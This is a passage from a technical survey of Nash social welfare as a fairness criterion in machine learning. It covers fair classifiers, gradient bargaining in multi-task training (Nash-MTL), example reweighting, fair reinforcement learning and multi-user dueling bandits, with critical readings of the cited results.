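If the best classifier for a subset is right about a fraction β of it, the guarantee falls to αβ², where α is the subset's share of the data. The points that classifier gets right make up αβ of the data, so the guaranteed accuracy on them is αβ. They are a fraction β of the subset, so the guaranteed accuracy on the whole subset is αβ². For example, a group with 20 per cent of the data and a best possible accuracy of 90 per cent is guaranteed an accuracy of about 16 per cent.

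No method can offer a better general guarantee for every subset. Suppose one classifier is right about 75 people and its opposite is right about the other 25. If the first is used with probability *p*, accuracy is *p* for the larger group and 1 − *p* for the smaller. Beating 75 per cent for the larger group and 25 per cent for the smaller would require the two probabilities to add up to more than 1.

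This guarantee protects small groups only weakly. It stops a majority from taking everything, but a minority that needs different treatment may still get very little. Tossing a coin between any classifier and its opposite is right about each person half the time, so the guarantee is worse than a coin toss for any subset with less than half the data. In the case of the 75 and the 25, the proportional-fairness classifier gives the smaller group an accuracy of only 25 per cent.

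### Computing and testing the classifier

With a finite list of classifiers, the problem has one variable for each classifier's probability and one for each person's gain. The constraints are linear and the objective is concave, so the ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for convex problems, solves it in polynomial time.

Most families of classifiers are infinite. For these, Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume access to a learning procedure that takes a weight for each person and returns the classifier with the highest weighted accuracy. They apply the ellipsoid method to an equivalent problem, the *dual*, which has a weight for each person and one constraint for each classifier. The learning procedure finds the constraint most at risk of being broken, so the method needs only a polynomial number of classifiers. Solving the original problem with just those classifiers gives the answer to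 any chosen precision. However, finding the classifier with the highest weighted accuracy is hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers, so in practice people use substitutes such as logistic regression.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues also give a simpler greedy method. It picks the classifier that is right about the most people, gives it a probability equal to those people's share of the data, removes those people and repeats. The method keeps at least half of the guarantee.

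The experiments used a different shortcut, adapted from a voting rule. In each round it trains a classifier with each person weighted by 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of earlier classifiers that were right about that person. At the end it chooses among the classifiers at random, with probabilities proportional to the total weight of the people each one got right. The measured results therefore come from a heuristic that the proof does not cover.

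The two datasets were Adult, which has 48,842 records and income as the outcome, and COMPAS, which has 6,172 records on reoffending. The classifiers did not use race or gender. The table gives overall accuracy on test data.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| AdaBoost | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Proportional-fairness heuristic | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| BeFair, strict version | 0.79 | 0.70 |
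| BeFair, 10 per cent tolerance | 0.80 | 0.71 |

*Fair for All* also presents a second method, BeFair, which protects only groups that a linear boundary can separate from everyone else. It minimises overall error rather than maximising a product, while keeping each group's error close to that of the best classifier for that group. Because it protects fewer groups, it can offer small ones a much stronger guarantee.

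The proportional-fairness heuristic was 5 percentage points less accurate than logistic regression on Adult and 11 points less on COMPAS. But its errors were spread more evenly between people who were easy and hard to classify, and its accuracy on small subsets was far above the theoretical minimum. The subsets in these comparisons were defined by how confidently or correctly the models classified people, so the results do not show how the method would affect accuracy for groups such as women or Black defendants. Accuracy also counts wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances equally. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to bail, lending and admissions, where the two errors have very different consequences.

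More recent work has returned to named groups as players. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study decisions with a fixed number of places, such as specialist appointments. A group's gain is the number of its qualified members who get a place, divided by the size of the group. If each group's weight is its share *s*ᵢ of the population, the logarithm of the weighted product is

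log *T* − (*s*₁ × log(*s*₁/*q*₁) + … + *s*ₙ × log(*s*ₙ/*q*ₙ))

where *T* is the total number of qualified people selected per head of population and *q*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of them. The part in brackets, known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when all groups have the same gain and grows as they move apart. Maximising the product therefore balances the total against equality between groups.

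This balance matters when the selector knows much more about one group than another. Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 members each, 100 of them qualified, and there are 100 places. The selector can identify every qualified person in A but has no information about anyone in B, so a place given to B goes to a qualified person 1 per cent of the time. Equal opportunity would require giving about 99 places to B, and only about 2 qualified people would be selected. Maximising the product gives each group 50 places and selects 50.5 qualified people on average, compared with 100 if A got every place.

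Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the *price of fairness*, the ratio of the best possible total to the total under a fairness rule, can grow without limit for equal opportunity but not for their version of proportional fairness. When groups are weighted equally, a bound follows from the guarantee that each of *n* players gets at least 1/*n* of its largest gain. With two groups, each gets at least half of its maximum, so the total is at least half of the best total. This still allows a large loss, as the example shows. Han and colleagues argue that any method of optimising group fairness implicitly chooses a bargaining solution.

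### Patel's product of institution and individuals

An earlier proposal also included the decision-maker's utility in the product. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Patel (2018) objected that most work on fair prediction measured utility only for the institution, so wrongly refusing a loan counted only as lost profit for the bank. Patel's *Nash welfare product* multiplies the institution's utility by the utilities of all the individuals, with a weight in front of each factor.

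Patel's method adjusts the predictions of a linear classifier rather than searching for the policy with the largest product. It calculates the product in four cases, according to whether the bank lends and whether the applicant would repay. It uses the differences between these four values to derive a score for lending rather than refusing. The size of the adjustment depends on this score and on the applicant's distance from the classifier's decision boundary.

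Patel fixed the bank's weight at 0.5 to balance its profit against the utility of society. But this weight only rescales one factor, which does not affect how the product ranks outcomes, so it changes only the size of the differences used in the adjustment. Giving the bank as much influence as 100 individuals together would require raising its utility to the power of 100.

Patel tested the method in a simulation with 100 people, half white and half African American, with incomes based on the Adult data. In each of six rounds, everyone applied for a loan, the bank decided, and gains or losses followed. Each person's weight depended on income and changed before the next round. Over the six rounds, the product rose and income differences between people shrank, while error rates were similar to those of calibrated equalised odds, an existing correction method.

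Much of the increase in the product came from the weights themselves, as Patel acknowledges, so it is not good evidence that people became better off. The error rates are also hard to interpret, because the simulation drew each applicant's true outcome at random around the classifier's prediction and so partly tested the classifier against its own predictions.

A second test used real outcomes from the COMPAS data, for defendants aged 35 or younger with few prior offences. Over three random splits of the data, the method reduced prediction errors about as much as calibrated equalised odds, or slightly more. But neither test included a version that added the same utilities instead of multiplying them, so it's unclear whether using the product affected the results.

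### Neural networks

The sum of logarithms is concave in the gains, but training a neural network adjusts its parameters, and the gains are generally not concave in those. For example, a network that multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂ gives the same output whether both parameters are 1 or both are −1. At the midpoint between these settings, both parameters are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input. If the first two settings are the best available, the midpoint can be much worse, which is impossible for a concave objective.

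Training may therefore stop at a local maximum or another point where no small step helps, and where it stops can depend on the starting parameters. The proof of Pareto-optimality needs a global maximum, so it no longer applies. One can usually expect at most a *Pareto-stationary* model, from which no small change in the parameters improves every objective, though a larger change might.

*FAIRFORMER* (2026) is a neural network that divides indivisible items between people. It learns by gradient descent, on batches of randomly sampled problems, to maximise the average logarithm of people's values for their bundles. Assigning whole items would provide no useful gradient, so the network at first splits each item into fractions, and training gradually pushes these towards giving each item to one person. Since the logarithm weights each person by 1 divided by the value they receive, people who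 receive little have a large effect on each update. This discourages allocations that leave someone with nothing, but doesn't ensure that the final allocation has the largest product.

Separating prediction from decision is one way to keep the guarantee for part of the problem. Chen and Hooker describe two ways of adding a welfare function to machine learning. The first subtracts welfare, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the training loss, and works only if the training problem can still be solved efficiently. The second trains a model purely for accuracy and then maximises welfare using its predictions. Any kind of model can supply the predictions. If the decisions are probabilities or loan amounts, the second step may be a convex problem with a global maximum. The solution is then Pareto-optimal among decisions based on those predictions, although a different model might have allowed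 decisions that were better for everyone.

The second step still needs a suitable definition of gain. In a mortgage example, Chen and Hooker suggest measuring an applicant's utility as the predicted probability of repayment multiplied by the amount of the loan. Under Nash social welfare, the logarithm of this utility is log(probability) + log(amount), and the bank's decision doesn't change the first term. If the only constraint is a budget of 300 and three applicants have each asked for at least 100, each gets 100, whether their chance of repaying is 95 per cent or 5 per cent. The predictions would affect the loans if the bank were also a player, or if an applicant's gain included the harm from defaulting.

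## Bargaining between group gradients during training

Training changes a neural network's parameters in thousands of small steps, and a single step can help one group at another's expense. One can apply the Nash criterion to each step by choosing the update that maximises the product of the groups' gains from that update alone, instead of building the product of final gains into the training objective.

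### Gradients and conflicts

A group's *loss* measures the model's average error on its members. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The group's *improvement direction* is the negative of this gradient, and a small step in that direction lowers the loss fastest.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the improvement directions are (4, 0) for group A and (−1, 1) for group B. The *inner product* of a step and a group's improvement direction (the sum of the products of their matching entries) approximates how much a small step reduces the group's loss. A negative inner product means the loss rises.

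Two gradients *conflict* when the inner product of the improvement directions is negative, so the best small step for either group harms the other. Here it is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. Ordinary training with equally weighted groups averages the two directions, which gives the step (1.5, 0.5). A gains 6 from this step and B loses 1. The step favours A mainly because A's direction is nearly three times as long as B's.

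### The Nash step

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, proposed a step that avoids this. Their method, Nash-MTL, trains models to do several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a picture and estimating their distances. The players in the bargaining game are tasks, but the mathematics is the same for groups.

The reference point is the current model. Player *i*'s gain from a step *d* is the inner product *g*ᵢ·*d*, where *g*ᵢ is the player's improvement direction. The Nash step is the step, up to some fixed length, that maximises the sum of log(*g*ᵢ·*d*) over all players.

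1. Lengthening a step that helps everyone raises every gain, so the best step has the maximum length.
2. Among steps of that length, the best one cannot be improved by turning it slightly. The gradient of the objective must therefore point the same way as *d*, which means that *g*₁/(*g*₁·*d*) + … + *g*ₙ/(*g*ₙ·*d*) is a positive multiple of *d*.
3. Rescale *d* so that this multiple is 1, and write αᵢ for 1/(*g*ᵢ·*d*). Then *d* = α₁*g*₁ + … + αₙ*g*ₙ.
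4. Take the inner product of both sides with each *g*ᵢ. The left side becomes 1/αᵢ.

If *G* is the matrix whose columns are the improvement directions, the resulting equations are

*G*ᵀ*G*α = 1/α

where 1/α is the list of reciprocals. (These α are weights on the players and have nothing to do with alpha fairness.) Each player's weight is 1 divided by its gain, as in the first-order condition for any Nash solution.

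In the example, the equations are 16α₁ − 4α₂ = 1/α₁ and −4α₁ + 2α₂ = 1/α₂. The solution is α₁ ≈ 0.46 for A and α₂ ≈ 1.31 for B, which gives the step (0.54, 1.31). Both improve, A by about 2.16 and B by about 0.77.

Navon and his co-authors point out that with only two players, the Nash step has the same direction as the sum of the two improvement directions, each scaled to length 1. A fairness problem with two groups therefore doesn't need a bargaining solver. With three or more, the weights also depend on the angles between the directions, and a player whom the others hinder gets a larger weight to compensate.

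Multiplying A's loss by 10 would make its direction (40, 0) and its weight 0.046, leaving the step unchanged. Navon and colleagues call this invariance the only one of Nash's axioms that isn't natural for combining tasks, but they defend it because otherwise one large gradient can dominate. The case is less clear for groups, because A's loss may be steeper when the model serves A badly. The length of A's gradient then reflects something about A's need, which the Nash step does not take into account.

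Unequal weights can restore some of that information. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) assigns such weights to tasks. In the example, giving A two-thirds of the weight while keeping the step length fixed raises A's gain to 2.77 and lowers B's to 0.54.

### Cost and performance on several tasks

At every step, Nash-MTL needs a separate gradient for each player and has to solve the equations for the weights. Navon and his co-authors solve them approximately through a series of convex problems. On a benchmark in which a simulated robot learns ten actions, such as opening a window, training took 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 for a plain shared model. Recalculating the weights only once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds, and the success rate fell from 91 to 87 per cent. The success rate was 49 per cent for the plain shared model and 90 per cent for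 ten separate models.

On other benchmarks, Nash-MTL had mixed results compared with training a separate model for each task. It was 4 per cent better on average for three tasks on indoor scenes, but 6.8 per cent worse for two tasks on street scenes, where a rival method was 5.9 per cent worse. When predicting 11 properties of molecules, it was 62 per cent worse, although simply adding up the losses was 178 per cent worse.

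In the molecule test, a simple baseline that minimised the sum of the logarithms of the losses did 78 per cent worse than separate models, but it still beat most of the more elaborate methods. This baseline doesn't account for conflicts between gradients, but it is unaffected by the scale of each loss. Much of the advantage over adding up the losses may therefore come from putting the tasks on an equal scale.

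### Where the steps lead

Training by Nash steps can continue only while some small step helps every group. If B's improvement direction were (−1, 0), exactly opposite to A's, no such step would exist and the equations for the weights would have no positive solution. The model would then be Pareto-stationary, meaning that some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Here those weights would be 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B.

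Navon and his co-authors prove that the losses converge to those of a Pareto-stationary model under certain conditions, including that the losses are smooth and bounded below and that the steps shrink as the weights grow. If the losses are also convex functions of the parameters, the model converges to a Pareto-optimal one. Neural networks don't meet this last condition, so the usual guarantee for them is Pareto-stationarity.

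If the losses are smooth and no limits on the parameters are binding, every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but the converse is false. If the model is at a poor local minimum for group A, A's gradient is zero, so a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B satisfies the definition of Pareto stationarity however high B's loss is. A very different model might be better for both groups.

Maximising the product of the groups' gains at each step may not maximise the product of their final gains, even when the losses are convex. Suppose a model has one parameter *x*, group A's loss is *x*² and group B's loss is (*x* − 10)². Training starts at *x* = 12, where the losses are 144 and 4. Lowering *x* helps both groups until it reaches 10. Lowering it further would harm B, so training stops there, with total gains of 44 and 4 and a product of 176. The largest possible product is about 203, at *x* = 9.4.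 If training had started at −2, it would have stopped at 0, the other end of the Pareto front.

The two procedures differ because the reference point in Nash-MTL moves with the model. Each step's gains are measured from the current model, so no group has to lose what it has already gained. A procedure that uses gradient ascent on the final product keeps the original reference point and weights each group's direction by 1 divided by that group's total gain so far. If A had gained 1 in total and B had gained 4, the combined direction in the two-parameter example would be (4, 0)/1 + (−1, 1)/4 = (3.75, 0.25). This would help A but harm B, which has already gained more.

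Transforming a loss also affects the two procedures differently. Squaring B's loss multiplies its gradient by a positive number wherever the loss is above zero, so the exact Nash step stays the same. But in the one-parameter example, it moves the point with the largest final product from *x* = 9.4 to about 9.0. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) uses normalised gradients to build another bargaining step that is unaffected by transformations of this kind. This invariance is convenient when the choice of loss function is arbitrary, but it also means that the step uses only the direction in which each loss decreases, and not the size of the loss.

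Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, do try to maximise the final product of the improvements in the losses, measured from a fixed reference point. To find that point, their optimiser divides the network's parameters into blocks, one for each loss, and adjusts each block to reduce its own loss. It stops close to a Nash equilibrium, where no loss can be reduced further by changing its own block alone. The optimiser then takes the losses at that point as the reference and starts maximising the product.

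The method was tested on a network that solves a physics equation and on an image generator, without fairness objectives. Its second phase can still stop at a local maximum. Using the method for groups would also require deciding which parameters belong to which group, which would affect the reference point.

In practice, a Nash step may not help every player, because programs estimate gradients from random batches of data and many pass the step to an optimiser that changes it. The optimiser Adam, which Navon and his co-authors used in their scene experiments, rescales the change to each parameter separately. Its first update moves all parameters by nearly the same amount, so (0.54, 1.31) would become a multiple of (1, 1), and B would gain nothing.

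### Reweighting training examples

Zeng and colleagues use the Nash step to decide how much weight to give each training example. The method needs group labels only for a small validation set, not for the training data. The validation set contains equal numbers of examples for each combination of group and outcome, and in their tests on data about people it held between 4 and 30 records.

For each batch of training data, the method

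1. makes a trial update to the model;
2. calculates, for each group, how its validation loss would change if each example in the batch had more weight;
3. combines these rates of change into one direction, which determines the examples' weights;
4. discards the trial update and makes a real one with the new weights.

The rates in step 2 form the group's *hypergradient*, a gradient with respect to the example weights rather than the model parameters. In step 3, an example gets a positive weight only if learning from it would reduce the combined validation loss.

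Earlier methods combine the groups' losses in different ways. LtR averages them, Meta-gDRO uses only the largest, and FORML minimises the difference between the largest and the smallest. FORML therefore rewards raising the loss of the best-served group, which is levelling down. Zeng and her co-authors found that in most epochs (passes through the training data), under 3 per cent of the combined directions suited every group. This can't be typical of every method and dataset, because they also report that on data from a bank's telemarketing campaign, 60 per cent of LtR's directions suited every group, compared with none of FORML's.

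Their remedy combines the groups' hypergradients with the Nash step for the first 15 of 50 epochs, then switches to one of the three earlier rules. It also uses that rule during the first 15 epochs whenever the equations for the Nash weights have no solution.

The method has a second stage because bargaining does not aim at a particular fairness goal. In a simulation with two groups, bargaining throughout brought more of the runs to the Pareto front, but they tended to get stuck where they reached it, as in the one-parameter example. Switching to the second stage after 100 of 1,000 steps let the runs move along the front towards equal losses. Zeng and her co-authors leave open the question of why the second stage stays near the front.

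They also removed the proof's assumption, made by Navon and his co-authors, that the gradients are *linearly independent* (none is a weighted sum of the others) until the model is Pareto-stationary. This assumption is often unrealistic for groups, whose members may benefit from much the same changes, and it cannot hold if there are more groups than entries in the gradient. Taking inner products, as in step 4 of the derivation, gives the equations for the weights without it, but there must still be some step that helps every group.

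The weights can therefore be calculated even when two groups have identical directions, but the result depends on how people are divided into players, as in the radio example. With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the Nash step is (1, 1). If the first group is split into two subgroups that both have direction (1, 0), the step becomes (1.41, 1).

Zeng and her co-authors also prove that, with small enough steps, a bargained change to the example weights does not raise any group's validation loss. This guarantee applies to each step separately. The validation set contains only four people, so a lower loss on it is weak evidence of better predictions for everyone else.

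### Results on fairness data

The experiments used six datasets on income, telemarketing, credit default, crime, survival on the Titanic and school performance. The income data appear twice, grouped once by sex and once by race, making seven settings. Six of these have only two groups, so the Nash step there is just the sum of two normalised directions.

The main measure is *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows how adding the bargaining stage changed overall AUC and the largest AUC gap between groups, using averages over five runs. A negative change in the gap is an improvement.

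| Rule in the second stage | Overall AUC: median change | Overall AUC: range | AUC gap: median change | AUC gap: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LtR | +0.002 | −0.014 to +0.021 | 0 | −0.016 to +0.058 |
| FORML | +0.022 | −0.006 to +0.073 | −0.022 | −0.156 to +0.029 |
| Meta-gDRO | +0.011 | −0.021 to +0.027 | −0.005 | −0.019 to +0.006 |

Overall AUC rose in 15 of the 21 comparisons and fell in three. The gap narrowed in 12 and widened in five. So bargaining usually helped a little, and most with FORML, the rule whose directions conflicted most.

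The paper reports improvements of up to 10 per cent in performance and 67 per cent in fairness. The 10 per cent figure comes from FORML on the telemarketing data, where AUC rose from 0.706 (±0.101) to 0.779 (±0.027), with overlapping 95 per cent intervals. The 67 per cent figure comes from the Titanic data, where the fairness gap fell from 0.033 to 0.011 on a test set of 36 passengers, again with overlapping intervals.

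The clearest improvement was on the income data grouped by race, where the training set had only one high-earning American Indian person. Bargaining raised FORML's overall AUC from 0.710 to 0.775 and its worst-group AUC from 0.540 to 0.688, and reduced the gap from 0.290 to 0.134. But LtR without bargaining did better on all three measures (0.803, 0.755 and 0.090), so switching from FORML to LtR would have helped more on these data than adding bargaining to FORML.

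One of the paper's tables also overstates LtR's improvement over ordinary training on these data. It lists the change in the gap from 0.225 to 0.090 as −96 per cent, but the correct figure is −60 per cent.

Bargaining did worst on the credit and crime data. On the credit data, it lowered overall AUC for two of the three rules. It raised AUC for the third, FORML, from 0.554 to 0.611, but the gap widened from 0.017 to 0.033. On the crime data, the gap under LtR grew from 0.071 to 0.129. Zeng and her co-authors blame validation sets whose features carried little information about the outcome. On the crime data, bargaining also often failed to find a step that helped both groups.

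The two image tasks used small samples from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with class imbalances of 99 to 1 and 95 to 5. The groups were the image classes. Bargaining for the first 30 of 100 epochs gave higher accuracy overall and for the worst class, with less variation between runs.

On the real data, these comparisons are between two-stage and one-stage training, and none uses another way of combining hypergradients in the first stage. They support resolving conflicts early, particularly before using a rule like FORML, but they don't show that the Nash weights do this better than other weights would. Only the simulation tested that, and more runs failed to reach the Pareto front with the three alternatives than with the Nash weights.

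### A fairness measure as a player

Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, make a fairness measure one of the players. They train a model to predict how much each person would benefit from a resource, and a second program uses the predictions to allocate the resource by a version of alpha fairness. Training has three objectives:

- *prediction error*;
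- *disparity*, which measures how much the error differs between groups;
- *regret*, the fairness that the allocation loses because the predictions are imperfect.

The Nash step multiplies the improvements in these three. Wang and Chen compared it with a fixed weighted sum and with PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another and then adds the gradients together. They used records of 48,784 patients, with benefits constructed from illness and cost data, and a synthetic problem in which they could vary the imbalance between two groups. Each cell below gives regret, disparity and prediction error, averaged over five runs, and lower is better. The weights in the weighted sum are all 1.

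| Problem | Weighted sum | PCGrad | Nash step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, linear model | 0.131 / 34.1 / 175.5 | 0.216 / 63.7 / 306.6 | 0.172 / 76.7 / 298.4 |
| Patients, larger network | 0.130 / 25.3 / 126.8 | 0.130 / 24.8 / 136.0 | 0.129 / 25.8 / 126.4 |
| Patients, larger network, alpha of 4 | 32.4 / 109.1 / 377.9 | 29.0 / 23.8 / 143.3 | 27.4 / 24.4 / 139.1 |
| Synthetic, imbalance of 0.6 | 0.215 / 0.113 / 1.140 | 0.211 / 0.126 / 1.040 | 0.209 / 0.230 / 0.963 |

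Alpha is 2 except in the third row. With the linear model, the weighted sum beat the Nash step on all three objectives by wide margins. With the larger network, the methods performed almost equally.

The Nash step did much better than the weighted sum when alpha was 4. At that setting, regret was so much larger than the other two objectives that the weighted sum gave the same result as training on regret alone. The Nash step avoided this because it does not depend on the objectives' scales. However, PCGrad did almost as well as the Nash step, and a much smaller weight on regret might also have helped the weighted sum.

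On the synthetic data, the Nash step had the lowest average regret at four of the five levels of imbalance, but every margin was smaller than the variation between runs. Its disparity was high, even though disparity was one of the players in the bargaining. At an imbalance of 0.6, the disparity was 0.230, twice that of the weighted sum and about the same as the 0.228 from training for accuracy alone.

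The Nash step only requires each objective to improve on the current model and sets no target for the final disparity. Maximising the product of these small improvements can therefore lead to a model with a large gap between groups. Someone who needs the gap below a certain level would have to impose that limit separately or give disparity more weight.

Wang and Chen also cite earlier studies in which simple weighted sums with standard regularisation matched or beat more elaborate ways of combining gradients. Their own results suggest using the Nash step when objectives have very different scales and nobody knows how to set the weights, and even then comparing it with a weighted sum.

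## Nash social welfare in sequential decisions, selection and matching

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, or *state*, to collect as much reward as possible over time. With several players, each action gives every player a separate reward. A player's gain is its total reward over an episode, such as a day of deliveries. These totals usually depend partly on chance, so a designer has to decide whether to average each player's total before multiplying them together, or to multiply the totals first and average the products.

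### The product of expected totals and the expected product

Suppose a policy tosses a coin to decide which of two players gets a total of 1 and which gets nothing. Each player's expected total is 0.5, so the product of expected totals is 0.25. But one player gets nothing in every episode, so the expected product is 0. A policy that always gives each player 0.4 scores 0.16 on both measures. The coin toss is therefore better by the product of expected totals but worse by the expected product.

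Fan and colleagues use an example like this to argue for averaging last, because otherwise a policy could count as fair even though it is unfair in every episode. The argument is strongest when an episode happens only once. If the same two players face the coin toss 1,000 times, each collects about 500, which is better for both than a guaranteed 400. *AETDICE* (2026) treats the two approaches as separate criteria that lead to different optimal policies.

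Averaging last means that the product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms no longer rank policies in the same order. Suppose a lottery gives both players 1 or both players 9, with equal chances. Compared with a certain 6 for both, it has a higher expected product (41 against 36) but a lower expected geometric mean (5 against 6). Compared with a certain 4 for both, it has a higher expected geometric mean (5 against 4) but a lower expected sum of logarithms (2.20 against 2.77). Choosing a form therefore also means choosing an attitude to risk. Fan and colleagues use the expected geometric mean.

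### Why past rewards can matter

Under this criterion, the best action may depend on what the players have already received. Suppose one of ten players, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1, and the policy must then give 1 to nine of the ten. A policy that takes the first reward into account leaves out the player who received it, so everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1.

If the current state doesn't record who was lucky, a policy that depends only on the state can only leave out a player at random. This choice is right one time in ten, and otherwise someone ends up with nothing, so the expected geometric mean is 0.1. Averaging each player's total first hides this problem, because each player expects 0.1 from chance and 0.9 from the policy, and the geometric mean of these expected totals is 1.

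Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the expected geometric mean of the totals is also harder than maximising the geometric mean of the expected totals, for which efficient methods exist. Allocating indivisible goods one at a time is a problem of the harder kind, so the limits on approximating Nash social welfare for such goods apply here too.

### Welfare Q-learning

*Q-learning* is a standard method that keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Fan and colleagues' version, *Welfare Q-learning*, stores a separate estimate for each player in every entry. For each action, the program adds each player's estimate to what that player has collected so far, then picks the action whose sums have the highest geometric mean. This gives priority to players who have received little.

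The method doesn't fully maximise its objective, because the table contains averages. If an action leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, its entry is (0.5, 0.5), and the program chooses it over an action that always gives (0.4, 0.4). Averaging last was meant to avoid this choice.

Fan and colleagues offer a proof that the table converges, though they do not claim that the resulting policy is optimal. The proof relies on each round of updates bringing any two tables closer together, which can fail with more than one player. Suppose two actions are worth (4, 1) and (1, 3.99) in one table, and (4, 1) and (1, 4.01) in another. The tables differ by only 0.02, but the best action is worth (4, 1) in the first and (1, 4.01) in the second, so the values used to update earlier states differ by about 3. The method may still converge in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

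The experiments used two simulated grid worlds, with results averaged over 50 runs. In one, a taxi carries one passenger at a time, and each route is a player. In the other, the program collects gold, gems and swords, and each resource is a player. Fan and colleagues compared their method with three others:

- a weighted sum, with the weights that gave the highest Nash social welfare;
- the same table of estimates, but ignoring past rewards;
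- a rotation between policies that each serve one player, with the best switching interval.

Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash social welfare in both worlds. In the taxi world, the weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash social welfare, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Rotating between players did nearly as well as Welfare Q-learning in the taxi world, but worse at gathering resources, where it ignored nearby items of the wrong type. When the researchers raised the value of swords to 50, the weighted sum switched from neglecting swords to neglecting gems, whereas the Nash policy, which doesn't depend on units, kept roughly the same balance. Learning slowed as the number of players grew.

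### Regret and the worst-off player

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) multiply expected totals instead. They adapt Nakamura and Kaneko's axioms to policies and show that, when every state offers at least four actions, only Nash social welfare and rescalings of it that leave the ranking unchanged satisfy all four axioms. Their paper and Fan and colleagues' paper both first appeared in 2022.

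The decisive axiom allows a comparison of two policies to depend only on the ratio between each player's totals under them. Maximising the smallest total violates this axiom, and so does the *generalised Gini* rule, a weighted sum that gives the largest weight to the worst-off player. Both rules compare one player's total with another's, so the result won't persuade anyone who wants such comparisons.

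Mandal and Gan also study programs that don't know in advance how actions affect the state. Their measure is *regret*, the total amount by which a program falls short of the best policy while it learns. With *n* players, *H* steps per episode, *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes, their algorithm has these bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors:

- *n* × *H*^(*n*+1) × *S* × √(*AT*) for the product;
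- *H*² × *S* × √(*AT*) for the smallest total and for the generalised Gini rule.

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of the order of *n* × (*H*/2)^*n* × √(*SAT*) for the product. This grows exponentially with the number of players, mostly because the product's range does too. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so each player's total can reach *H* and the product of *n* totals can reach *H*^*n*. As a share of the largest possible value, the upper bounds become *nHS*√(*AT*) and *HS*√(*AT*), which differ only by a factor of *n*.

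Finally, Mandal and Gan compare the Nash-optimal policy with the policy that is best for the worst-off player. Every player gets at least 1/*n* as much under the Nash-optimal policy as under the other. This follows from the guarantee for convex sets, since randomising between policies averages their expected totals. The bound is tight. Suppose one policy gives two players (1, 1), another gives them (0, 101), and the program can randomise. Maximising the smaller expected total selects (1, 1). Maximising the product of the expected totals uses the second policy 49.5 per cent of the time, for expected totals of (0.505, 50.5). The first player's expected total falls by almost half, and it gets nothing in nearly half of the episodes.

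*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) produces a set of policies that are near-optimal for a range of generalised means, which is useful when people cannot agree on one welfare function. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses Nash social welfare to combine rewards learned from several parties' feedback. Its error bounds shrink at the same rate for Nash social welfare, the average and the minimum, so in that setting people can choose among them on ethical grounds rather than by how hard each is to learn.

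### Bandits and pairwise comparisons

A *bandit* problem has only one state. The program repeatedly chooses from the same options and learns how good each one is. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) calls the plain product an unnatural objective for learning and uses the geometric mean, which removes the problem of scale. However, Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) report in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* that with *n* players, regret (the total shortfall) then grows with the number of rounds *T* as *T*^((*n*−1)/*n*). Halving the average shortfall per round takes about 4 times as many rounds with two players and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

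The difficulty comes from players whose gains are near zero. If nine players each have a gain of 1 and the tenth has 0.0001, the geometric mean is about 0.40, but it falls to 0 if the tenth gains nothing. The program therefore needs extremely precise estimates of the gains of badly served players.

Ahmed and Ghasemi study choices that affect many people at once, such as the music in a shared workplace, when people can only say which of two options they prefer. In each round the program plays two options, and every user compares them. Ahmed and Ghasemi assume each user has a favourite that beats every other option more than half the time. An option's score for a user is twice the probability that it beats this favourite, so the favourite scores 1 and an option that always loses to it scores 0. The program looks for the lottery over options that maximises the product of the users' expected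 scores.

With *K* options and *D* users, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of *T*^(2/3) × min(*K*, *D*)^(1/3). For a single set of preferences, existing algorithms' regret grows only with log *T*. Regret is higher with several users because the program must play a user's favourite option to learn how the others compare with it. If everyone else hates that option, the product is zero while the program is learning.

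Ahmed and Ghasemi's two algorithms match the *T*^(2/3) growth up to logarithmic factors. Both first run a tournament to find each user's favourite option. One then compares every option with every favourite, computes the best lottery and uses it from then on. The other keeps exploring, but less and less often. The table shows results from a simulation with ten users and ten options, averaged over 30 runs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all users have equal totals.

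| Rule | Average user's total score | Worst-off user's total score | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, explore first | 110,179 | 70,546 | 0.118 |
| Nash, keep exploring | 109,633 | 71,798 | 0.116 |
| Maximise the sum of scores | 113,473 | 47,101 | 0.200 |
| Play a random user's favourite | 100,076 | 73,568 | 0.088 |

Exploring first under the Nash rule gives the average user 3 per cent less and the worst-off user 50 per cent more than maximising the sum does, which seems a good trade. Playing a random user's favourite gives the worst-off user slightly more still, but it gives the average user about 9 per cent less than the Nash rule does.

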